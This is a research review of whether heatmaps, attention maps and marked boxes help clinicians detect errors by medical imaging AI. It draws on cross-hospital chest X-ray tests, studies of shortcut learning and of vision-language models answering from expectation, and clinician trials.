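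*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) criticises the many studies that draw the map for the true label or use only images that the network got right. In a clinic nobody knows the true label in advance, so the tool has to draw the map for whatever label it outputs. In the paper's example, a network calls a tiger shark a hammerhead, and the map suggests that the shape of the tail misled it. This map helps to explain the error, at least to a viewer who can tell the two sharks apart.

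Selvaraju and colleagues saw something similar in 2016 and presented it as a strength of their method, Grad-CAM. They wrote that it showed that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such explanations help an engineer who knows the prediction is wrong and wants to find out why, but they are less useful to a reviewer who has yet to decide whether it is right, because a reasonable explanation gives her a reason to accept it.

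*Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a network that searches brain recordings for the brief spikes that occur between epileptic seizures. In examples from one patient, its saliency maps for false alarms highlighted parts of the signal that look very much like real spikes. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned the right features, and it may well have. But because the highlighted part of a false alarm resembles a spike, a reviewer still has to work out for herself whether it is one.

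A heatmap may not even distinguish the model's top label from its second choice. *CASE* (2025) compared maps for a network's top two labels on the same image and found that popular methods often highlight much the same region for both, even when the labels have little in common. If the maps for "pneumonia" and "lung lesion" look alike, they cannot help a radiologist choose between the two. *CASE* also cites HIVE, a study with human participants by Kim and colleagues, as finding that existing methods often give indistinguishable explanations for right and wrong predictions. Most of this evidence consists of examples or everyday photographs, and none of it measures how often a heatmap on a medical image would reveal an error.

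### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues measured that directly. They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model decided whether each of up to twelve findings was present in each X-ray, making 303,768 decisions. The researchers called each reported finding a flag.

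A warning would be most useful when a model moves to a new hospital. Both models could still rank X-rays by how likely they were to show a finding, but the cut-offs set at the NIH worked badly elsewhere. DenseNet-121 caught 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH and fewer than 1% at Stanford. Between 47% and 66% of flags were also false positives, depending on the model and the site.

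To measure how plausible a heatmap looks, the researchers calculated a ratio they call anatomical enrichment. They outlined the chest on every X-ray, then divided the share of the heatmap inside the outline by the share of the image the outline covered. If the chest takes up 60% of the image and 96% of the heatmap lies on it, enrichment is 0.96 / 0.60 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1, and a map mostly on the background scores below 1. In the two-by-two example, if the chest filled the left-hand column, enrichment would be (5/6) / (1/2), or about 1.67.

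They then measured how well enrichment separated right flags from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the cut-off for reporting the finding.

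| Model and site | Wrong flags | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 65% | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 49% | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
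| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 63% | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

For DenseNet-121, the plausibility of the map distinguished correct from incorrect predictions no better than chance at the NIH and Stanford. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, though less so than the model's confidence. For ViT-B/16, it stayed close to chance at every site. Confidence was itself a modest guide. Under the normal-distribution assumptions behind d′, its best AUROC of 0.685 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.68, and the best figure for enrichment corresponds to about 0.42.

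The result was poor because DenseNet-121's maps nearly always looked plausible. At every site, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for right and wrong flags alike, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. Even if all of those low-scoring flags were wrong, a radiologist who rejected exactly those would catch no more than about one wrong flag in fifteen. Chapagai and colleagues explain that strong evidence for a finding produces a confident false positive, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. ViT-B/16 had the opposite problem. Between 21% and 51% of its flags scored below 1, depending on the site and on whether the flags were right, so implausible maps were too common among right flags to serve as a warning.

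The last column of the table shows how much enrichment adds to other error signals, since a map might be a weak signal alone and still improve a better one. The researchers built an error detector that combined the model's confidence with a check of whether it gave a similar answer for the mirror image of the X-ray. They fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied both versions to the other half and to the new hospitals. Adding enrichment never improved the detector by more than 0.005 for flags, or 0.008 for findings that the models had not reported. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

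Adding enrichment made DenseNet-121's detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had changed from very slightly negative to moderately positive. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once the detector had taken confidence into account, so it learned a small negative weight for enrichment, −0.071. When the researchers refitted the detector on the Hanoi data, the weight was +0.348. The detector carried over from the NIH therefore treated high enrichment as a warning, although in Hanoi it was a mild sign that the flag was correct. A hospital buying the tool would not know which relation applied to its own patients. Even after refitting with local data, enrichment did not reliably improve the detection of wrong flags at any site.

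Most of the difference between the hospitals probably comes from the mix of findings. An enlarged heart, for example, produces the most concentrated maps of any finding because the heart is large and central. It accounted for about 3% of DenseNet-121's flags at the NIH and 15% in Hanoi. If those flags were also right more often than the others in Hanoi, concentrated maps would seem to predict correct flags there, even though they didn't within any single finding. Chapagai and colleagues checked enrichment finding by finding, wherever there were at least 20 right and 20 wrong flags. Enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 comparisons for DenseNet-121 and none of 23 for ViT-B/16, while confidence beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

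LIME and SHAP did not do better. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per site, their enrichment for DenseNet-121 rose in the same way, from chance or below at the NIH to 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi. For ViT-B/16, it stayed near chance at every site. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP mostly agreed on which maps were concentrated on the chest, but LIME agreed only weakly with either. A radiologist's impression of how plausible a finding looks could therefore depend on which method the vendor chose. Both models passed the weight test on Grad-CAM, so those maps did depend on what the networks had learned.

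In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of wrong flags slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Maps did carry some information about missed findings. When DenseNet-121 failed to report a disease that was present, its map for that disease was more concentrated on the chest than when the disease was truly absent. Chapagai and colleagues see these as near misses, with real evidence that was too weak to reach the cut-off. Confidence already reflects most of this, since a near miss by definition has a score close to the cut-off. But after the researchers refitted the detector at each hospital, adding enrichment raised AUROC by between 0.024 and 0.052 for both models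 at Stanford and for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. To get that benefit, a hospital would need its own labelled cases and a tool that computes maps for unreported findings as well as reported ones.

The study's NIH labels come from software that read the radiology reports, and they contain errors, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably right. That would push the NIH figures towards chance. Such errors can't explain the Stanford result, because panels of radiologists set those labels, but Stanford supplied only 480 flags for DenseNet-121 and few cases of some diseases. The researchers added the finding-by-finding checks and the local refitting to their original plan, and they call both exploratory. They also did not try heatmap methods designed for transformers, which might suit ViT-B/16 better than Grad-CAM does.

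More important, the researchers tested only one measure of each map, its concentration on the chest (enrichment). A patch over a skin fold at the top of the lung scores as high as a patch over a real pneumothorax, so enrichment can't detect a mistake that a radiologist might notice by looking at what lies under the patch. Other measures, such as how much the different methods disagree, might better distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. No radiologists took part, and Chapagai and colleagues say they cannot tell how readers would use the maps at a new hospital.

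## Can a heatmap reveal an answer that came from expectation and not from the image?

Some hospitals print their name in the corner of every X-ray. If one of them supplied most of the pneumonia cases in a training set, a network can learn to associate the name with pneumonia. Its heatmap for "pneumonia" may then have a red patch in that corner. A radiologist can notice the mistake because the name is visible and lies outside the lungs, where pneumonia could not be.

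An error that comes from expectation may not correspond to any part of the image. When a model outputs "pneumonia" because the referral note suggests it, the cause is in the note, but a heatmap can highlight only parts of the image. It may highlight the lungs because they are associated with pneumonia.

An example with invented numbers shows how similar a heatmap can look whether the answer came from expectation or from the image. In this example, the model's score for "pneumonia" is the sum of what the words and each part of the image contribute.

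| | Words | Right lower lung | Left lower lung | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from expectation | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 96% |
| Answer from the image | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 96% |

Once the software rescales the colours, both patients get the same heatmap, with bright red over the right lower lung and a patch half as strong on the left. Without the X-ray, the first patient's probability would still be 95%, while the second's would drop to 57%. Real models combine words and images less simply, but rescaling can still hide how little the image contributed.

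Some visible shortcuts are also hard to spot. If a network has learned to associate chest tubes with disease and a tube crosses the lung, the red patch will lie on the lung.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps helped to find

Researchers use the terms "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" for features that correlate with a label in the training data but have no real connection to the disease. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites as an example a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from and averaged its heatmaps over a sample of images. The averaged heatmaps showed that the corners contributed strongly, and in individual images the network had detected a metal token that technicians place in the field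 of view.

*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) also describes a network that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays but relied on medical devices and lettering in the images. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reports that interpretability methods showed that some COVID-19 systems relied on such confounders. *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022) compared two classifiers by applying Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to more than 100 test images. In its examples, one network's maps highlighted the lung changes that doctors look for, while the other's often highlighted shoulders and arms and sometimes missed the lungs entirely.

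A single map that marks a shoulder could be noise, and Chapagai and colleagues' test across hospitals found many such maps on correct outputs of one model. But if a hundred maps mark shoulders, the model probably has a problem. *ExSum* (2022) makes a related point with a dataset in which most COVID-19 images carry the watermark of one specialist hospital. Saying that a model relies on the watermark means that it will probably do so on any image that has one, which is a claim about the model and not about one patient.

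### A signal that nobody suspects

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can check whether the heatmap highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who has no such suspicion. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added an irrelevant signal to the training images of one class, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background.

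To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes and measured how often the answer switched. They labeled networks that switched more than 85% of the time as spurious, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal as normal. They therefore knew what a perfect explanation would show.

They tested four heatmap methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backpropagation. They did not test Grad-CAM. They compared maps using a visual similarity index, on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a perfect map that marks only the tag.

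| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they marked it nearly as much when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient marked it slightly more when the network ignored it. A red patch on a hospital tag is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

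For the case where nobody suspects a signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the signal. On hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. The lower scores don't fully support this, because by their own rule of thumb a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has only one network and no second map for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

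They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. They warned some participants beforehand about possible spurious signals. Among those who were not warned, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and had TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model depends on a concept the user names. Participants who had been warned and had SmoothGrad heatmaps still gave a median rating of 3.

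*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions the negative conclusion. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for unknown spurious signals, and the paper proposes a common score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task. An explanation could well contain a detectable trace of a shortcut that people looking at it would miss.

### When the usual answer wins

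Multimodal models, also called vision-language models, take in an image and text and write their answer one word at a time. They learn from enormous amounts of text, so they have strong expectations about what an image is likely to show. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average counting accuracy was 17%, and they gave the usual answer about 76% of the time. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background was part of what prompted the usual answer.

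Medical images have the same problem. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) found that models did better on typical anatomy than on unusual anatomy, and that telling them the image probably showed an atypical case reversed the gap. The experiment cannot show whether expectation changes where a model looks or only what it answers. *HalluCXR* (2026) collected 15,408 outputs from six models on chest X-rays and found that five of them invented findings on normal images, with near-perfect confidence. They invented common findings too often and missed rare ones, as one would expect if they relied on what is usual.

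Models can answer even when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images but supplied no images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked 200 times for a diagnosis from non-existent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined.

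### Similar maps for right and wrong answers

A common way to draw a heatmap for a multimodal model is to use its attention weights. The model cuts the image into patches and, as it produces each word, gives every patch and every earlier word a weight. It then adds up their contents in proportion:

information retrieved = Σ_j weight_j × value_j

Here value_j is a list of numbers encoding what the model has extracted from patch or word j. An attention map shows only the weights of the patches, so a reviewer can't tell from it what information the model extracted from each one.

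Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, measured how much this omission matters. They collected pairs of scans of the same patients, one plain and one taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes many tumours easier to see. They then asked models the same question about both scans. In one example, a model reported a single liver tumour from the plain scan and correctly reported several from the enhanced one, but the attention maps for the two answers were very similar. The researchers found the same pattern in brain and breast scans.

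They then took liver questions that a model had answered wrongly from the plain scan but correctly from the enhanced one, and swapped either the attention weights or the values between the two runs.

| What the run received from the other scan | Qwen3-VL | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scan, with enhanced weights | +22 points | +35 points |
| Plain scan, with enhanced values | +38 points | +58 points |
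| Enhanced scan, with plain weights | −8 points | −12 points |
| Enhanced scan, with plain values | −25 points | −32 points |

The figures are changes in accuracy. Every plain-scan answer in this set started out wrong, so almost any disturbance could raise accuracy, and the gap between weights and values is more informative than either gain alone. The values mattered more in both directions and for both models. These errors may come from missing detail in the plain scan rather than from expectation, but either way a radiologist would see almost the same map beside a right answer and a wrong one.

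*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of everyday images, gives more direct evidence about expectation. It used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that held the answer. In the deeper layers of several model families, attention concentrated on the marked part even when the answer was wrong. In one error, a model attended to the right part of the picture but connected the brand name "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. The researchers suggest that the dominance of text is one cause of such errors, but they did not test this separately.

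The attention of medical models often misses the relevant part of an image. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of eight such models with regions that clinicians had helped to select, using about 28,000 questions. Attention matched the relevant regions less well than it did on everyday photographs. This does not make heatmaps a better warning of wrong answers, because the comparison did not separate right answers from wrong ones. If maps often miss the relevant region anyway, a misplaced patch is weak evidence about any particular answer.

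Heatmaps are harder to interpret when a model writes a whole report, because the raw map for a word such as "effusion" also reflects the prompt and every earlier word, as *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) explains. The method in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) estimates this interference from the maps of the earlier words and subtracts it. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) instead takes the map from a word in the prompt, which the generated text cannot affect. These corrections show more clearly which region goes with a word, but they don't remove a finding that the model wrote from expectation.

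### Hiding the finding

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they replaced an X-ray with one from a patient who differed on the finding in question, the three multimodal models that used the image at all still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question it answered, whatever the image. Software could still draw an attention map for it, because the model assigns weights to patches of the image whether or not they affect the answer.

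For 452 of the questions, a radiologist had marked the finding with a box. The researchers blacked out the box and asked again.

| Model | Correct answers that changed with the finding hidden | Correct answers that changed with a matching area elsewhere hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |

At least two-thirds of the correct answers therefore stayed the same when the marked evidence was removed. Some of these answers still had support in the image, since 176 of the cases had a second box that stayed visible, and a disease can leave signs outside its box. But among the cases with a single box, still only 13% to 38% of the answers changed. The models were no more confident when their answer depended on the marked region, so a confidence score would not have shown the difference either.

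Lotfinia and colleagues also had three radiologists read the X-rays. The two who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the best system scored 73%. The radiologists worked without the models' answers or maps, so the study does not show whether they would have caught the models' errors.

No published study appears to have measured how many errors reviewers catch when they see attention maps from a multimodal model that is answering from expectation. Some report generators draw a box around each finding they describe, but no study appears to have measured how often they box a finding that isn't there, or how reviewers respond. A box around an absent finding comes from the same model as the false sentence, so it would plausibly land where that finding usually occurs. The box might still help, because a radiologist can look inside it and see clear lung. But if she has read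 the referral note the model was given, she may see the faint shadow she expects.

### One patient or a thousand

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanations cannot assure a clinician that the output for an individual patient is right. A heatmap over the lung does not show whether the network responded to an opacity, the edge of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. The clinician has to infer the reason, and she will tend to assume that the network used the feature she would have looked for. The paper recommends validating a model thoroughly on patients from inside and outside the hospital where developers built it. It accepts that explanations can be useful for developing and auditing models, but warns against requiring them.

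*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an individual output so they can judge it better, but finds every current approach somewhat unsatisfactory. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the opposing arguments, including experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

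For a single patient, the evidence mostly supports Ghassemi and her colleagues. When plain and enhanced scans were swapped, the highlighted location stayed nearly the same while the content behind the answer changed, which is the gap they describe. The exception is a patch in an impossible place, such as the corner of the film. Such a patch is a reason to look again, even though the dog and hand networks show that it may mark something the network ignored. A trial with deliberately biased models has tested whether clinicians act on these patches.

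The case for auditing is stronger. An auditor can line up hundreds of maps, choose images with and without a suspected marker and compare models, none of which a radiologist can do with one patient in front of her. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) continues this line of work, using interpretability methods to find and correct spurious behaviour in medical models. Auditing succeeded with the COVID-19 classifiers, but Adebayo and colleagues show that it works best when the auditor already suspects a particular marker and that marker is visible in the image.

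Validation can miss shortcuts too. A model that relies on the hospital's name will keep scoring well at that hospital and may lose accuracy only elsewhere. Testing it at a second hospital can reveal the drop, and heatmaps can then suggest the cause. For answers that come from expectation, an auditor would learn more by swapping or removing the image and counting how many answers stay the same.

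## Do clinicians catch more AI errors when the image is marked?

Several research groups have measured how a marked image affects a clinician's decision about a single patient, but most of their experiments lack at least one of three things needed to test error-catching: wrong AI outputs, a comparison without explanations, and results split by whether the AI was right.

### A model that looked at the bones

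The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial published in JAMA in 2023 that tested heatmaps on deliberately biased models. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause.

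Each clinician saw two cases without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy. Another six cases came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. In three of these, the ratings came from a standard model, and in the other three, from models the researchers had trained to be biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each set of ratings.

The trial assigned 457 clinicians who completed at least one case, 231 to ratings alone and 226 to ratings with heatmaps. The university gives the same total, but press reports differ on the number of participants. The trial's gender figures cover only about 418 people.

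One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Bones usually become less dense with age, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. This was a favourable test for heatmaps because the model's bias involved features visible on the X-ray. A clinician who saw that a pneumonia rating was based on the bones had good reason to ignore it.

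The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI help. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell when they used the models, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost because of the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval rules out a full recovery but is consistent with a worthwhile partial recovery or a slight harm.

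Written reasons made Khanna and colleagues' medical students more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With the heatmaps here, estimated accuracy rose slightly in both cases. If both gains are real, heatmaps make a flawed tool somewhat safer to use. The tool would do more harm than good once more than about 20% of its ratings were biased like these if clinicians saw ratings alone, or about 33% if they also saw heatmaps. But these thresholds depend on small differences that may be due to chance, and clinicians who saw both a heatmap and a biased rating still did much worse than they would have alone.

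The trial reports accuracy by model and not by whether each rating was right, and the standard model was presumably wrong at times too. The results therefore do not give an error detection rate, although the biased models come close to a test of wrong outputs.

The heatmaps may have helped so little for several reasons. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The researchers thought that clinicians might need more training with explanations, and that an image might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In the pneumonia example, a clinician would have to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that the model was responding to age, and conclude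 that the rating was worthless for this patient. The highlighted patch may also have seemed less odd than it was, because ribs cross the lungs on a chest X-ray and a patch over thin ribs can easily pass for one over diseased lung.

### Boxes and typical cases

A 2024 experiment in the journal Radiology compared two kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers presented as an AI tool about as accurate as experts, but a panel of radiologists had prepared the advice.

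Each physician received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. The physicians could accept the advice, edit it, or replace it with their own diagnosis. The table shows how often their final diagnosis was right and how long they spent on the advice.

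| | Boxes | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, advice right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy, advice wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time, advice right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time, advice wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes did clearly better than those who saw typical cases. When it was wrong, about three in four final diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. The 2.5-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance, and the researchers say this part of the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the true difference somewhere between boxes being 11 points worse and 6 points better, so the experiment can't show that the two are equally risky.

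The results also allow a rough estimate of how well the physicians told right advice from wrong. If every right diagnosis after right advice, and every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice, counts as accepting the advice, d′ is about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with typical cases. The physicians who saw boxes did better, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. There is no sign that the boxes raised the error detection rate.

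The numbers for single cases are too small to settle anything. In one case, the advice wrongly reported pneumonia in the lingula, a part of the left lung next to the heart, on a normal X-ray. Of the physicians who saw a box there, 6 of 28 correctly called the X-ray normal, compared with 11 of 28 who saw a typical case. In another, the advice mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, and 6 of 27 physicians who saw a box were right, compared with 2 of 31 who saw a typical case. A box marking a mistaken finding might make it more convincing in some cases and lead the physician to the real one in others.

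#### Quick acceptance

The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly a physician agrees or disagrees with the advice. The score is roughly the degree of agreement divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative score, and slow decisions of either kind score close to zero. A physician who agreed fully after 10 seconds would score about four times as high as one who agreed fully after 40.

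Physicians who saw boxes had higher scores, and the increase was almost the same whether the advice was right (1.37 in the researchers' statistical models) or wrong (1.32). The researchers describe simple trust as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could increase overreliance.

The measure does not fully support that description. A box shows a physician where to look, so she may check the advice faster but just as carefully. A physician who glances at the marked spot, sees an obvious pneumothorax and agrees after 10 seconds gets the same score as one who agrees after 10 seconds without looking. The result for wrong advice is more worrying, because careful checking should lead to more disagreement there. But physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on wrong advice and were not significantly less accurate, so much of the higher score may come from speed alone.

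The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis. Radiologists rated right advice as considerably more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated the two much more similarly. So the radiologists had some sense of when the advice was poor, even if they did not always act on it.

When the advice was right, boxes helped physicians outside radiology only if the tool reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes particularly swayed non-specialists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence advice that came with a typical case.

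The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the boxes made physicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice than a bare diagnosis would have. Also, three radiologists, rather than a model, drew the boxes and chose the typical cases. They made the boxes tighter when the tool's stated confidence was higher, to imitate a good AI system. Radiologists drawing a box for a wrong diagnosis are likely to put it where that diagnosis would look most plausible, whereas a real model might mark a shoulder or the corner of the film. The explanations in the experiment were therefore probably more persuasive than those many real tools would give.

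### Marks on correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that asked 222 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays were marked to show where the condition was visible, and others were unmarked. The researchers labeled the advice as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

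Marking the image raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, and with marked images they were about as accurate as radiologists. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, though they seemed to benefit more on the hardest case. The non-radiologists also rated the quality of marked advice about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

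All of the advice was correct, so a physician could have scored 100% by copying it. The study therefore cannot show whether the marks helped physicians see the finding or only made the advice more convincing.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions that included incorrect AI suggestions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' overreliance on those suggestions. Here too, people had designed the explanations by hand. This experiment and the Michigan trial, which paired heatmaps with models trained to be biased, are the best available evidence on whether marked images help clinicians catch AI errors. Neither found a clear benefit.

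### Heatmaps added step by step

Some researchers show each reader the image, the AI's output and the heatmap in turn, recording a decision at each step. Ud Din and colleagues describe one such study, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas (brain tumours) on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised this to 88.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Of the changes the explanations prompted, 31% were wrong.

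Judging by these figures, the heatmaps seem to have changed few answers. A gain of 0.8 points across 875 readings is about seven more correct answers. If 69% of the changes corrected a mistake and 31% introduced one, about 18 changes would produce that gain, or one for every 50 readings. The surgeons had already seen the AI's prediction when the heatmap appeared, so most had probably made up their minds. Overall accuracy also does not show whether the heatmaps led them to reject wrong predictions.

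Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the order by showing the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis. In their study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each read three examinations of the arm, wrist or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They decided whether there was an abnormality, saw a heatmap and decided again, and then saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. On one abnormal examination, it was 99.3% confident in the wrong answer.

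| | Unaided accuracy | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, its diagnosis made a much bigger difference to accuracy than the heatmap did. When the AI was wrong, both groups became less accurate after seeing the heatmap and again after seeing the diagnosis, although these declines were not statistically significant. Working alone, both groups had been more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. They often had the right answer before they saw the AI's output, and some then abandoned it.

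On abnormal examinations, the heatmap significantly reduced accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6% averaged across the two groups. Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps and qualified radiographers after 14.3%. Trust in the AI fell in both groups during the study, by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

The students and radiographers did poorly even without help, partly because about 43% used a mobile phone, only 3% used a diagnostic workstation, and they could not see all the images side by side. No group received the diagnosis without a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the heatmap weakened or strengthened the effect of a wrong diagnosis. It does show that seeing a heatmap alone, before any diagnosis, did not help these readers anticipate the AI's errors.

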